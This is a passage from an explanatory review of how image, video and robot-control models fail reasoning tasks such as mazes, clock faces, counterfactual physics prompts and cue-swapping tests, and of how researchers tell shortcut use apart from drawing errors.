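| Triangular (new) | 40.14% |
| Square (new) | 30.00% |
| Hexagonal (the training shape) | 23.29% |
| Circular (new) | 8.28% |

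On triangular and square mazes, this model even beat models that the researchers had trained on those shapes. They suggest that hexagonal mazes prepare a model for the simpler shapes because their corridors can run in more directions. The model must have learned something general about connecting two points through corridors, rather than only what a solved 3×3 hexagonal maze looks like, although it still failed most of the time.

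These results also help to interpret Sora 2's failure on unfamiliar shapes, because they show that some of the difficulty comes from the shapes themselves. This version of Bagel did better on square mazes, which were new to it, than on hexagonal ones, which it had already seen. Circular mazes were the hardest by far.

Sora 2 solved 40% of the square mazes but none of the hexagonal or circular ones. If its success had varied between shapes in the same proportions as Bagel's, it would have solved about 31% of the hexagonal mazes and 11% of the circular ones, or roughly 15 and 6 out of 50. This suggests that familiarity is part of the explanation, but the evidence is weak because the two tests used different mazes and graders, and Bagel's training on hexagons probably raised its hexagonal score.

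### When a constant error rate doesn't fit

Zhou and colleagues also trained Bagel on 4×4 to 6×6 mazes from VFScale, a dataset made by another team, and tested it on larger ones with one try each. The results can be used to check the formula for a model that follows the rule but makes errors at a constant rate. The last row of the table is calculated from the measured 10×10 result, assuming that path length grows in proportion to the maze's area.

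| Maze size | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 | 12×12 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured success | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.5% | 54.0% | 36.2% |
| Constant error rate | 97% | 95% | 92.5% | 89% | 84% |

The model does far worse on the two largest maze sizes than a constant error rate per step would predict. Each step must become less reliable as the maze grows, perhaps because the corridors are narrower, the path is harder to plan, or the picture is less like the training examples.

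The left side of the table also shows that the highest score doesn't necessarily mark the size a model was trained on. The model did best on 8×8 mazes, which were larger than any in its training set, and slightly worse on 6×6 mazes, which it had trained on. A tester who saw only the curve might have mistaken 8×8 for the training size.

### Separating length, precision and familiarity

Making a maze larger usually changes several things at once. The path gets longer and passes more junctions. If the picture stays the same size, the corridors also get narrower. In a picture 1,024 pixels wide, each cell is about 341 pixels across in a 3×3 maze and 64 in a 16×16 maze. The maze may also become more or less familiar to the model.

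In Zhou and colleagues' test on large mazes, a version of Bagel trained on 8×8 mazes often drew correct stretches of path near the start and the exit but failed to join them in the middle. It rarely coloured cells that weren't on the path. This suggests that it could draw accurately enough and that the length of the path was the problem, which is how the researchers interpret it. But corridor width and familiarity changed along with path length, so the result can't rule them out.

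A tester could vary path length alone by keeping the grid at 8×8 and moving the start and exit, so that the correct path is 6, 12 or 24 cells long. The corridors would stay the same width and the pictures would look similar. If success still fell steeply as the path got longer, grid size couldn't be the cause.

To measure drawing precision, the tester could print the correct path as a faint grey line and ask the model to trace it in red. The model would not need to plan, so any failure would come from drawing or from not following the instruction. Suppose a model traces 50% of 16×16 mazes correctly but solves only 5% of them without the line. If drawing errors are equally likely in both cases, the model plans the right path about 10% of the time (0.05 / 0.5). Improving its drawing alone would raise its score to about 10% at most.

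Testing the effect of familiarity requires puzzles that are unusual but no harder. A square maze can be redrawn with wavy corridors, keeping every junction and the path length the same. In Sudoku, an 8×8 grid with 2×4 boxes would be a good test because it is much less common than the standard 9×9 grid but has proper boxes and fewer cells. With a similar share of cells left blank, a model that applies the rule should do at least as well on 8×8 as on 9×9. If a model did clearly worse on 8×8, neither the number of steps nor the size of the cells could explain the result.

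Cai and colleagues' method of varying the number of clues is useful for a similar reason. It changes the difficulty of a Sudoku without changing the grid, but it doesn't isolate reasoning completely because a puzzle with fewer clues also requires the model to draw more digits.

Repeated tries can help distinguish random slips from a consistently wrong method. If a model's results vary because of luck or unsteady drawing, and it solves a puzzle 5% of the time, it has about a 79% chance of solving it at least once in 30 independent tries. A model that makes the same mistake every time will fail all 30.

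Zhou and colleagues ran a test of this kind, comparing Bagel with groups of ten people aged 6, 12 and 18. The model had as much time as the people and could produce as many solutions as fit, at about 7.5 seconds each. People did better with more time, especially on the harder puzzles. The 18-year-olds solved 60% of the 7×7 queens puzzles within 225 seconds, enough time for the model to make 30 attempts. The model's success rate stayed roughly flat as the time increased. If its attempts differed from one another, this suggests that most of its failures had a more systematic cause than unsteady drawing. Veo 3, by contrast, did better on mazes with repeated tries, so at least some of its failures there were occasional slips.

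## What do the wrong pictures show?

Two models can fail the same maze in different ways and both score zero. One draws a path through a wall, while the other draws a legal path through a different maze that it made up. In failure-case analysis, researchers sort wrong outputs by type of error to work out what each model was doing.

### Sorting the errors

Testers should define the error types before looking at the outputs, so that they don't fit the categories to a theory they favour. They then take a random sample of failures, because hand-picked examples tend to be the striking ones. With 100 failures, the share of each type has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. At least two people label each picture separately. The testers then ask which explanation would have predicted each type of error, and run a further check if several explanations would have predicted the same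 one.

| Error | Example in a maze | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the input | The path is right except where it crosses one faint wall | Draw the walls thicker |
| Inferring the wrong solution | The path keeps to the corridors but stops at a dead end | Ask for the route in words |
| Drawing a right solution badly | The path takes every correct turn but wobbles over the walls | Ask the model to trace a printed path |
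| Altering the puzzle | A wall disappears where the path needs to go | Ask for the maze back unchanged |
| Producing a familiar picture | A solved maze appears that has little to do with the input | Change the maze and see whether the output changes |

One picture can contain several errors, so labellers should mark every type they see.

Raw agreement between labellers can mislead when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

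**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two people label 100 failed mazes. Each labels 90 of them "crossed a wall", and they agree on 84. If each had used that label at random for 90% of the mazes, they would still have agreed on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. On the κ scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they score only (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11.

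MMGR has a real case of this on ARC puzzles, where a model must infer a rule from example grids. The model judge agreed with people on 94.9% of the Veo 3 outputs they checked. But Veo 3 solved only 4.8% of the ARC puzzles, so a judge that marked every output wrong might have agreed with people about as often. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the many failures partly explain the high agreement.

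### Redrawing the maze

In MMGR's maze task, an image model has to draw a blue path from start to finish, and a video model has to move a green square to a red one. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether each output changed the maze, crossed a wall or reached the target. A solution has to reach the target without changing the maze or crossing a wall.

GPT-4o's image generator reached the target in 73–90% of cases, depending on the type and difficulty of the maze, but solved almost none of the mazes. It changed the maze in 60–95% of cases. A program that compared the walls before and after found an average overlap of 0.32, where 1 means identical walls.

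The model clearly did not solve the maze it received. A natural explanation is that it produced a familiar picture, a maze with a line through it. Another possibility is that it couldn't copy fine detail, so it would have redrawn the maze even if it had worked out the route. Asking the model to return the maze unchanged would help separate these explanations. If it still redrew the maze, the redrawing would be weak evidence about whether it can solve mazes.

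A newer OpenAI model, GPT-Image-1.5, provides a rough version of this check. According to the same judge, it changed at most 5% of the mazes and reached the target in 81–90% of cases. Yet it solved only 3–13% of one of the two types of maze, when it should have solved most of them if poor copying had been the only obstacle. Its main error was now crossing walls. The two models may differ in other ways, but copying the mazes more accurately clearly wasn't enough to solve them.

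### Going through the walls

Veo 3's results depend heavily on who or what labels the videos. The model judge labelled 16–26% of the videos as having wall crossings and 39–52% as solved. Human reviewers noticed that the green square often slipped through walls during fast movements, which the judge had missed. A program that tracked the square found crossings in 96–99% of the videos of medium and large mazes. It counted about 11% of the small mazes as solved and none of the others. The program's labels matched people's labels on 95.6% of the Veo 3 videos that people checked, so its figures are more credible than the judge's.

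The wall-comparison program may also be wrong. It marked 96–98% of GPT-Image-1.5's small mazes as changed, but almost none of the largest ones. It would be odd for a model to copy a 13×13 maze faithfully and redraw a 3×3 one. The program may have counted a harmless difference, such as a slight change in the picture's size, which Cai and colleagues blame for an imperfect match in one of Veo 3's videos.

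Cai and colleagues attribute Veo 3's behaviour to pattern matching, partly because the square nearly always took a single direct route without backtracking. This is weak evidence, because a person who had worked out the route in advance would also draw it without backtracking. Sora 2's videos showed exploration or backtracking in 40–78% of cases, yet by the judge's count it solved at most 10% of the mazes and changed the walls in 45–68%.

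The wall crossings are more informative. They could come from a shortcut such as "move towards the red square", which works whenever no wall is in the way, or from a model that plans a legal route but can't steer accurately. The location of the crossings could help to distinguish these explanations, because the shortcut would cause crossings where a wall blocks the direct line to the target, whereas poor steering would cause small slips along the correct route. Without that breakdown, the videos suggest pattern matching but don't establish it.

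Alternatively, the walls may have moved. Cai and colleagues found a crossing in 94% of the Veo 3 videos with altered walls, and they conclude that crossings often cause the alterations. But their figures imply that about 90% of all the videos had a crossing, so 94% is only slightly above the overall rate. A better comparison is with the videos where the walls stayed intact, about 55% of which had a crossing. The two errors do go together, but either could cause the other. The program compares the square's route with the original maze, so it can count a crossing when a wall shifts and the square follows the new corridor.

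### True equations with the wrong number of matches

In GenPuzzle's 300 matchstick puzzles, a picture earns 100 points if the corrected equation is true, the symbols are legible, the total number of sticks is unchanged and the model has moved exactly the required number. Otherwise it earns nothing. Seedream 5.0 Pro had the best average score, 10.67, which means it solved 32 puzzles. Nano Banana 2.0 solved nine and GPT Image 2 solved one.

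Zhao and colleagues report that the wrong pictures often showed a true equation made with the wrong number of sticks. In others, the change was small and plausible but moved too many or too few sticks.

For example, the false equation 6 + 4 = 4 can be written with sticks in the style of a digital clock. Moving one stick turns the 6 into a 0, which gives 0 + 4 = 4. Both versions use 18 sticks. The equation 1 + 4 = 5 is also true, but a picture of it would use only 15.

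The models that made this error seem to have selected for a true equation without accounting for the sticks. Bad drawing alone explains the error poorly, because accidentally leaving out a stick usually makes an equation false or a symbol illegible. For instance, removing any single stick from 0 + 4 = 4 never leaves a true equation.

That could be a shortcut, since a model has presumably seen far more true equations than false ones and can draw a true one without keeping track of the sticks. But a model could also have worked out a new equation for the puzzle and miscounted the sticks. If the same few equations appeared as answers to different puzzles, that would be good evidence of a familiar pattern. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether this happened, or how often each type of error occurred, so pattern matching is only a possibility here too.

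### When the model knows the answer

The main rival explanation is that the model finds the right answer but can't draw it. MMGR's results give this some support. On maths problems, where the answer is written, Nano Banana Pro scored 72.7%, close to the 74.1% that the language model Gemini 3 Pro scored in text. On mazes, where Nano Banana Pro had to draw a path, it scored 9.2%, compared with 59.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. But these are different systems, so the comparison doesn't establish that Nano Banana Pro had found the routes it failed to draw.

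A better test compares a single model's knowledge with its pictures. In *GIR-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted models to draw each of 300 animals, plants and places in two ways. One prompt named the subject, such as the Charging Bull statue in New York. The other described it without the name, as a sculpture that Arturo Di Modica cast in 1989 and that now stands near the stock exchange. Every model's pictures were less like the reference photos when the prompt gave only the description. An inability to draw the subject can't explain this difference, because both prompts asked for the same subject.

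The models also had the relevant knowledge in some form. The open unified models correctly answered 87–97% of questions about photos of these subjects. But recognising a statue in a photo is easier than identifying it from a description of its history, so some models may not have known what the description referred to.

In one example, Li and colleagues could read Bagel's reasoning. Bagel correctly inferred that a picture should contain the words "I Have a Dream" and wrote itself a more explicit prompt, but failed to draw the words. When the researchers gave it only the explicit prompt, it drew them correctly. So Bagel could infer the answer and draw it, but hadn't used the answer in its first attempt.

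### Separating reasoning from drawing

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UReason*, tested this on a larger scale. Their prompts describe a situation from which the model has to work out what to draw, such as how many objects remain after several changes. They compared three conditions on 500 prompts:

1. The model draws directly from the original prompt.
2. The model first writes out its reasoning, ending with a description of the picture, and then draws with all of this text in view.
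3. The model draws from that final description alone.

Bagel's pictures were right 6.6% of the time in the first condition, 17.8% in the second and 62.6% in the third. All eight open models in the study did better in the third condition than in the second, by 7.6 to 44.8 points. Bagel's written reasoning was correct 93.4% of the time, so most of its wrong pictures followed correct reasoning.

In another test, Yang and colleagues replaced Bagel's own descriptions with ones that people had checked against the correct answers. Its score rose to 69.6%. This allows a rough accounting of the 82.2% of pictures that Bagel got wrong in the second condition:

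- 44.8 points disappear when Bagel sees only its own final description.
- Another 7.0 points disappear when it gets a checked description.
- The remaining 30.4 points are failures to draw what a correct description asks for.

The split is approximate because each condition produces a new set of pictures with its own random errors. Still, the rival explanation, that Bagel cannot draw the answer, accounts for a substantial part of its failures, but the largest part is failures where Bagel had worked out the answer and could draw it under better conditions.

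The extra length of the text explains little of this. Repeating the final description eight times lowered Bagel's score by only 6 points. The content of the earlier text seems to matter more. While drawing, Bagel gave its intermediate reasoning more than half as much attention weight as the final description. The researchers suggest that this reasoning may interfere with the drawing, though attention weights alone can't establish the cause.

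If that is right, a model may be taking a shortcut after all when it draws, even if it knows the answer. It could be drawing whatever the text mentions, which works for ordinary captions but fails when the text mentions things that shouldn't appear in the picture. For example, if a prompt describes seven apples and someone eats three of them, the full text mentions seven, three and four, while the final description mentions only four.

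Yang and colleagues also sorted Bagel's errors in the second condition. In 75.4% of them, the reasoning was right but the picture had a mistake such as a wrong count, position or word. In 10.6%, the model misunderstood the instruction, for example by drawing computer code instead of what the code would display. In 8.2%, the picture contained objects nobody had asked for, and the remaining 5.8% came from wrong reasoning.

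These percentages may not apply to mazes or Sudoku. UReason's prompts are all text, so the models didn't have to read a puzzle from a picture or leave most of that picture unchanged. The study also excluded commercial systems such as Nano Banana Pro, because the researchers couldn't tell whether one model does both the reasoning and the drawing.

### Adding a planner

ViGoR-Bench offers a less direct test for commercial models. Han and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, break each task into steps, which the image model carried out one after another. If the main difficulty were working out the solution, this help should improve results a lot.

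| Model | Solved alone | Solved with planner | Visual quality alone | Visual quality with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 13.4% | 19.7% | 87.6% | 52.0% |
| Nano Banana | 16.3% | 22.3% | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 46.4% | 40.2% | 95.1% | 83.9% |

With 918 items, changes of about six points are unlikely to be due to chance. The two weaker models improved, so finding the solution was part of their problem, but they still failed about four-fifths of the tasks.

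Han and colleagues suggest that small drawing errors build up over the steps, which fits the lower visual quality of all three models' pictures. This could explain why Nano Banana Pro did worse with a planner. Or the planner's solutions may have been worse than the ones Nano Banana Pro would have found by itself. The experiment changed both the source of the plan and the number of drawing steps, so it can't separate these explanations. Giving the model a complete, checked solution and asking for one picture would be a cleaner test.

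In VGI-Bench, He and colleagues did something similar for video, rewriting the prompts for some tasks to describe the solution as explicitly as possible. This helped some models, especially commercial ones, but the gains were limited, and the open model HunyuanVideo 1.5 barely improved. Even with the solution in the prompt, the models often failed to carry it out. The prompts may be partly to blame, since it is hard to describe every movement of a rope as someone unties a knot.

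### Errors in newer video models

He and colleagues describe three recurring kinds of failure in VGI-Bench's videos:

- *Physical collapse*: a laptop tilts, but the cup lying on its lid doesn't roll off.
- *Rule violation*: cars leave their own coloured tracks and drive through walls.
- *Object or state inconsistency*: a second car appears halfway through a maze.

These are examples without counts, so we can't tell from them which failure is most common. The benchmark's separate scores for progress and rule-keeping give a partial answer. On the structured puzzles, Seedance 2.0 scored 64.8 for both, while MiniMax-H3 scored 59.0 for progress and 80.8 for rule-keeping. Seedance made slightly more progress but broke more rules. HunyuanVideo 1.5 scored 11.9 for progress and 65.1 for rule-keeping, so its main problem was lack of progress.

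Seedance 2.0 completed the task without breaking any rule in 14.0% of its videos, the highest rate of any model, while people solved 97.1% of the tasks. People who failed usually miscounted moves or overlooked a detail, and almost never altered the puzzle. This difference from the models is partly due to the test format, because people marked the original picture or described their solution aloud, which gave them little opportunity to change the puzzle by accident.

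The style of the input also affects how well models do. When He and colleagues redrew some realistic scenes as line art but kept the structure of each task, the ranking of the models changed noticeably, and open models were especially sensitive to the new style. Errors on schematic puzzles like MMGR's mazes may therefore partly reflect an unfamiliar style. Such errors would still show a reliance on familiar pictures, but that is a different problem from failing to apply the rule that a path can't cross a wall.

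Finally, to see when the errors arise, He and colleagues decoded unfinished videos from four open models at several points during denoising and labelled the solution visible at each point. Between steps 10 and 20, 24.8% of the videos switched from one wrong solution to another, and none switched from wrong to right. Between steps 20 and 40, 90.6% kept the same solution. Switches from right to wrong did not exceed 2.6% in any interval.

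The solution was usually wrong as soon as it became visible, and right solutions seldom became wrong as the models added detail. This is evidence against added detail being the main cause of their errors. It doesn't show whether the models never had the answer or, like Bagel in UReason, had it in some form but didn't use it when they began generating the picture.

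## What happens when the instruction contradicts the familiar picture?

In a counterfactual test, the tester asks a model for something that is unlikely given its training data, such as a clock that shows 2:35. Clocks in advertisements nearly always show 10:10. Drawing 2:35 should be about as hard as drawing 10:10, since both take the same dial and two hands, but reproducing the familiar picture now gives the wrong time.

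Each output follows the instruction, shows the familiar picture, or is wrong in some other way. The familiar picture is evidence of a shortcut only if it appears far more often than it would through accidental errors. Other wrong outputs can have other causes, such as the random seed in Khanbayov and Kurban's gravity tests. They identified the seed's effect by running every request with every seed and calculating how much of the variation came from the request and how much from the seed.

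### Clocks that keep showing ten past ten

Cazzaniga (2026) asked image models for three identical clocks in a row showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in *It's Always 10:10*. Only the part of the prompt about the time changed. Two AI models read the dials without knowing the requested times, and their readings fell into the same category for 96% of the dials. The table covers 20 current models, except for the last row, which covers 18 because two don't accept a general reference image.

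| Request | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time mentioned | – | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hand positions in words | 30% | 18% |
| Words plus a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

Writing the times in digits helped, but two-thirds of the pictures still had at least one wrong clock. Of the 309 wrong clocks, 136 (44%) showed 10:10. If the hands had pointed in random directions, only about 1% would have counted as 10:10, so chance can't explain this.

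Individual models differed enormously:

| Model | Dials at 10:10, no time mentioned | Pictures right, digits | Pictures right, drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Pro | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 24 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

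MAI Image 2.5 and Flux.2 Pro drew every clock at 10:10 even when the prompt gave other times. Seedream 5 Pro has almost as strong a default, but it stopped drawing 10:10 when the prompt gave a time. Ideogram 4.5 rarely draws 10:10 and still got every picture wrong. A strong default is therefore a shortcut only if it persists when the prompt clearly asks for something else.

With the reference drawing, most of these models could draw the hands in the right places, but they could have copied the angles, so this doesn't show that they can work out the positions from "2:35". Some models copied the drawing's flat style, which may have made the clocks easier to draw or read. In six pictures from a pilot study, the models included the requested time as text on the dial but left the hands at 10:10.

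*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability more directly on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older open model. The model put both hands within 6° of the requested time in fewer than 1% of pictures. The researchers then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 clock pictures in which 10:10 appeared less often than the average time. Accuracy stayed below 1% when they gave the time as text. When they gave the angles of the hands as numbers, accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on which AI system read the clocks.

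So the model could learn to draw nearly any time, but specifying the time in writing worked poorly. For the successful version, the researchers also steered the model's attention to the area around each clock hand during training. Without this, accuracy was only about 10%.

Their results also show why a tester should look at the wrong answers themselves. By one reader's estimates, the hands in pictures from four older models were off by 88° to 92° on average. Hands pointing at random would be off by 90° on average, but so would hands always set to 10:10, because the requested times were spread evenly around the dial. The times in the pictures show a bias toward 10:10, which made up 34% of readable clocks from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 48% from the newer Flux.2.

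### Changing the laws of nature

A clock test involves only one habit. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, extended the idea to school-level physics, chemistry, biology, geography and sociology. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food every time the farmer comes, until Thanksgiving. Their benchmark, CF-World, has 1,092 scenarios with three prompts each. An invented example would be:

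- *Factual (L1)*: ice cubes in a glass of water.
- *Explicit counterfactual (L2)*: ice is denser than water, so the ice cubes in a glass of water lie at the bottom.
- *Implicit counterfactual (L3)*: ice is denser than water. Show ice cubes in a glass of water.

A model judge scores each picture from 0 to 1. Most of the score depends on the feature that the law determines, here the position of the ice, and the rest on image quality and the consistency of the scene. If a tested model scores below 0.5 on the factual prompt, Lei and colleagues set its two counterfactual scores for that scenario to zero.

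They also calculate two retention measures, the Prior Resistance Rate (PRR) and the Reasoning Retention Rate (RRR), from a model's average scores:

**PRR = L2 / √L1**

**RRR = L3 / √L2**

A plain ratio would treat a fall from 0.90 to 0.72 the same as a fall from 0.10 to 0.08, since both models keep 80% of their score. Dividing the second score by the square root of the first gives 0.76 and 0.25, so a model doesn't rate well just because its first score was too low to fall far. Despite their names, these measures don't give the share of its score that a model keeps. A model that scored 0.76 at both L2 and L3 would have an RRR of 0.87, not 1.

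These are the results for nine of the 14 models, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge:

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | PRR | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Nano Banana | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
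| Bagel with written reasoning | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Bagel | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

All 14 models scored highest on facts, lower on explicit counterfactuals, and lowest on implicit ones. Several of these models now have newer versions.

Lei and colleagues point out that models with higher factual scores don't always do proportionally better on counterfactual prompts. With Qwen3-VL as the judge and five runs per model, Qwen-Image scored higher than FLUX.2-dev on factual prompts (0.837 to 0.815) but lower on explicit counterfactuals (0.338 to 0.425). They suggest that stronger expectations about the world may make it harder for a model to draw something that contradicts them.

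This evidence is weak. When Gemini is the judge, FLUX.2-dev is ahead on facts too, and the four models with the best factual scores also have the four best explicit scores. It is safer to conclude that two models with similar factual scores can differ a lot once the laws change.

### What the gap between stated and unstated outcomes isolates

Several things contribute to the drop from L1 to L2. The model has to override a habit and draw an unusual scene, and the grading is also stricter. For counterfactual prompts, Lei and colleagues warned both judges that models often draw ordinary objects, and told Qwen3-VL to score doubtful cases harshly. Their instructions for factual pictures were more lenient. They also set some counterfactual scores to zero, which increases the drop.

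L2 and L3 give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in whether the prompt states the outcome. The law, the scene, the expected picture and the judge's instructions are all the same, so the gap mainly measures how much scores drop when a model has to work out the outcome itself. When the prompt states the outcome, GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro score nearly the same, at 0.74 and 0.76. When it doesn't, GPT-Image-1.5 falls to 0.56 and Nano Banana Pro only to 0.67, so inferring the outcome seems to be a bigger problem for GPT-Image-1.5 than for Nano Banana Pro.

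Even this gap is only partly about inference, because the words "lie at the bottom" also counteract the usual picture of floating ice. Without them, a model might infer that the ice sinks and still draw it floating, much as Bagel often reasoned correctly in UReason and then drew something else.

Bagel's results here support this caution. Over five runs, written reasoning raised its L3 score from 0.172 to 0.285. It raised the L2 score more, from 0.295 to 0.435, although the L2 prompts already state the outcome. Reasoning must have helped with something besides inference, perhaps by turning the prompt into a plainer description.

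Some failures have little to do with familiar pictures. Lei and colleagues also tested ten open models on 33 rules using simple symbols that required little drawing. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 with both the real and the altered rules, and FLUX.2-dev scored 0.53 with the real rules and 0.52 with the altered ones. Janus-Pro-7B's score did fall, from 0.19 to 0.07. If familiar pictures were the only obstacle, these models should have done well with the real rules.

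An earlier test of GPT-4o supports the same point. As reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4o makes beautiful images but fails basic reasoning tests, UCLA study finds*, researchers told the model that "left" meant "right" and then asked for a dog on the left. It put the dog on the left, following the word's usual meaning instead of the new rule. A dog on the right is just as easy to draw and presumably just as common in photos, so a familiar visual pattern can't explain the error.

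### Odd tools and useless ones

In *TAILOR*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) changed the tool in 80 everyday tasks. Each task has one regular tool, two unconventional tools that would work, and two that wouldn't. For example, a heavy book can stand in for a hammer, but a sponge can't cut a carrot. Using both kinds of substitute is a good precaution, because a model that always shows the tool working would be right about the book but wrong about the sponge.

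As in CF-World, some prompts state the outcome and others leave the model to predict it. The table shows human ratings of interaction accuracy. This is the percentage of checklist questions that a picture or video satisfies, covering the outcome and the use of the tool.

| Model and prompt | Regular | Unconventional | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2, outcome unstated | 78% | 55% | 51% |
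| Nano Banana 2, outcome stated | 76% | 60% | 55% |
| Sora 2, outcome unstated | 72% | 49% | 45% |
| Sora 2, outcome stated | 70% | 46% | 47% |

Accuracy fell by 16 to 24 points when the tool was unusual. The scores for the two kinds of substitute are close, so always showing success can't fully explain the drop, though partial credit for other checklist questions may hide some of the difference. When given impossible tools, image models most often failed by ignoring or changing what the prompt specified. In one example, a sponge cut a carrot as if the sponge were rigid.

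Li and colleagues write that stating the outcome often lowered performance. Their human ratings don't support this for image models, whose interaction accuracy rose in 10 of 12 comparisons. For video models, it rose in 6 of 12. Where stating the outcome helped, the gain was usually only a few points, so predicting the outcome wasn't the models' only difficulty.

However, the scenes weren't equally hard to draw with all three kinds of tool. When the outcome was unstated, people rated the visual quality of Nano Banana 2's pictures 4.4 out of 5 with regular tools, but 3.7 and 3.6 with the two kinds of substitute. Some of the lost accuracy may come from trouble drawing unfamiliar scenes.

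In *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that generate video with sound. Of their 321 prompts, 53 deliberately broke the laws of physics or ordinary experience. For example, one was for a cat that opens its mouth and barks, with the sound matching its lips. Cats and barking are both common in videos, and only the pairing is strange. Human raters scored the leading commercial models 45–69% lower on these prompts than on ordinary ones.

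### When the usual picture is a sensible answer

One objection to these tests is that people also rely on common expectations. Someone who asks for "a watch" probably wants one that looks like the watches in shops, and a designer asked for a barking cat might suspect a typo. When a prompt leaves a detail open, filling it in the usual way is helpful.

A clock showing 10:10 is an error when the prompt asks for 2:35, but not in Cazzaniga's pictures with no requested time. A model can handle both cases, as Seedream 5 Pro does by drawing the requested time when there is one and the common time when the prompt doesn't specify one. CF-World's explicit prompts also remove ambiguity about the intended output, because they state both the altered law and its visible result.

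The objection is stronger for the implicit prompts. If ice were denser than water, it would sink, but many other altered laws would have several possible consequences. Lei and colleagues had five of the paper's co-authors review 3,000 candidate scenarios and kept the 1,092 that at least two approved. The lack of a single clear visual outcome was one of the main reasons for rejection.

That review is useful, but the reviewers saw the proposed outcomes alongside the scenarios, and an outcome may seem obvious only after someone has read it. A stronger human control would give people only the implicit prompt and ask them what the picture should show. Testers could then drop any prompt where people disagree or expect the usual picture. The crowd workers in McCoy and colleagues' study were this kind of control, and their even scores showed that BERT's errors didn't just come from reasonable readings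 of unclear questions.

### How a word brings its usual picture along

Some prompts cause errors without altering any law. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a butterfly in a bee's hive. This is possible, but the model strongly associates butterflies with flowers and may draw the butterfly on a flower. The paper says that concept A contextually contradicts concept B if the model associates A with a third concept, C, that conflicts with B.

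They traced these associations to individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that the system splits a prompt into. An attention map shows which parts of the picture each token influences. In a picture of a howling wolf, the token "howling" was linked to the wolf's mouth and to the moon, which wasn't in the prompt. For "a woman writing with a dart", the tokens "writing" and "dart" both influenced the area around the hand, but "writing" influenced it more, and the model drew a pen.

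Changing the prompt during generation gives stronger evidence than attention maps. When the prompt was "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the model began to lay out a night scene with a moon in the earliest denoising steps. Huberman and colleagues then started with a prompt for a dog and a bird at midday and switched to the original prompt a few steps later. By then the daytime layout was fixed, and the model turned the dog into a wolf and the bird into a bat.

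A language model can write these temporary prompts automatically. On a scale from 20 to 100, this method raised the average score of the image model FLUX.1-dev from 57.2 to 66.2 on 40 contradictory prompts, and from 44.3 to 62.1 on another 100 difficult ones. Its score on simple, ordinary prompts hardly changed, from 93.5 to 93.1. So the model could draw more of the unusual scenes than its first attempts suggested. The scores are still far below those for ordinary prompts, partly because the method can't fix basic weaknesses such as trouble drawing an exact number of things.

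CF-World offers weaker support for the same explanation. Lei and colleagues replaced the names of key objects or attributes in the explicit prompts with descriptions, so "a lemon" might become "a small, sour yellow fruit". All ten open models improved, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. Associations with particular words seem to matter, but they account for a small part of the failures on that benchmark.

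### Swapping the cue

Testers have to guess which associations a commercial generator has learned. *When Listening Becomes Easier* avoided this by creating the association during training. It trained robots on task A with cue A and on task B with cue B, then tested them with the cues swapped.

In one simulated version, a robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right, as the instruction specified. During training, the background was always brown for the left and white for the right. The swapped tests reversed this pairing. This design controls for difficulty unusually well, because the robot had practised both movements and seen both backgrounds, and only the combination was new.

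In this table of averages from three training runs, the shortcut rate is the share of swapped trials in which the robot followed the background:

| Model | Success, usual pairing | Success, swapped | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 0% | 100% |

All four models perform very well on the usual pairing and very poorly on the swapped one. The shortcut rate shows that they failed for different reasons. Three did what the background suggested in every trial, while SmolVLA never did and failed in other ways. SmolVLA-V1, one of the three, learned from the same demonstrations as SmolVLA but uses a different vision-language model, so training data alone don't determine whether a model takes a shortcut.

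The strength of the cue matters too. In a test on a physical robot, the colour of a cup was correlated with the side where the robot had to put it, and SmolVLA-V1 had a shortcut rate of 17.5%. The rate rose to 100% after the researchers added a blue towel to the background for one of the two sides.

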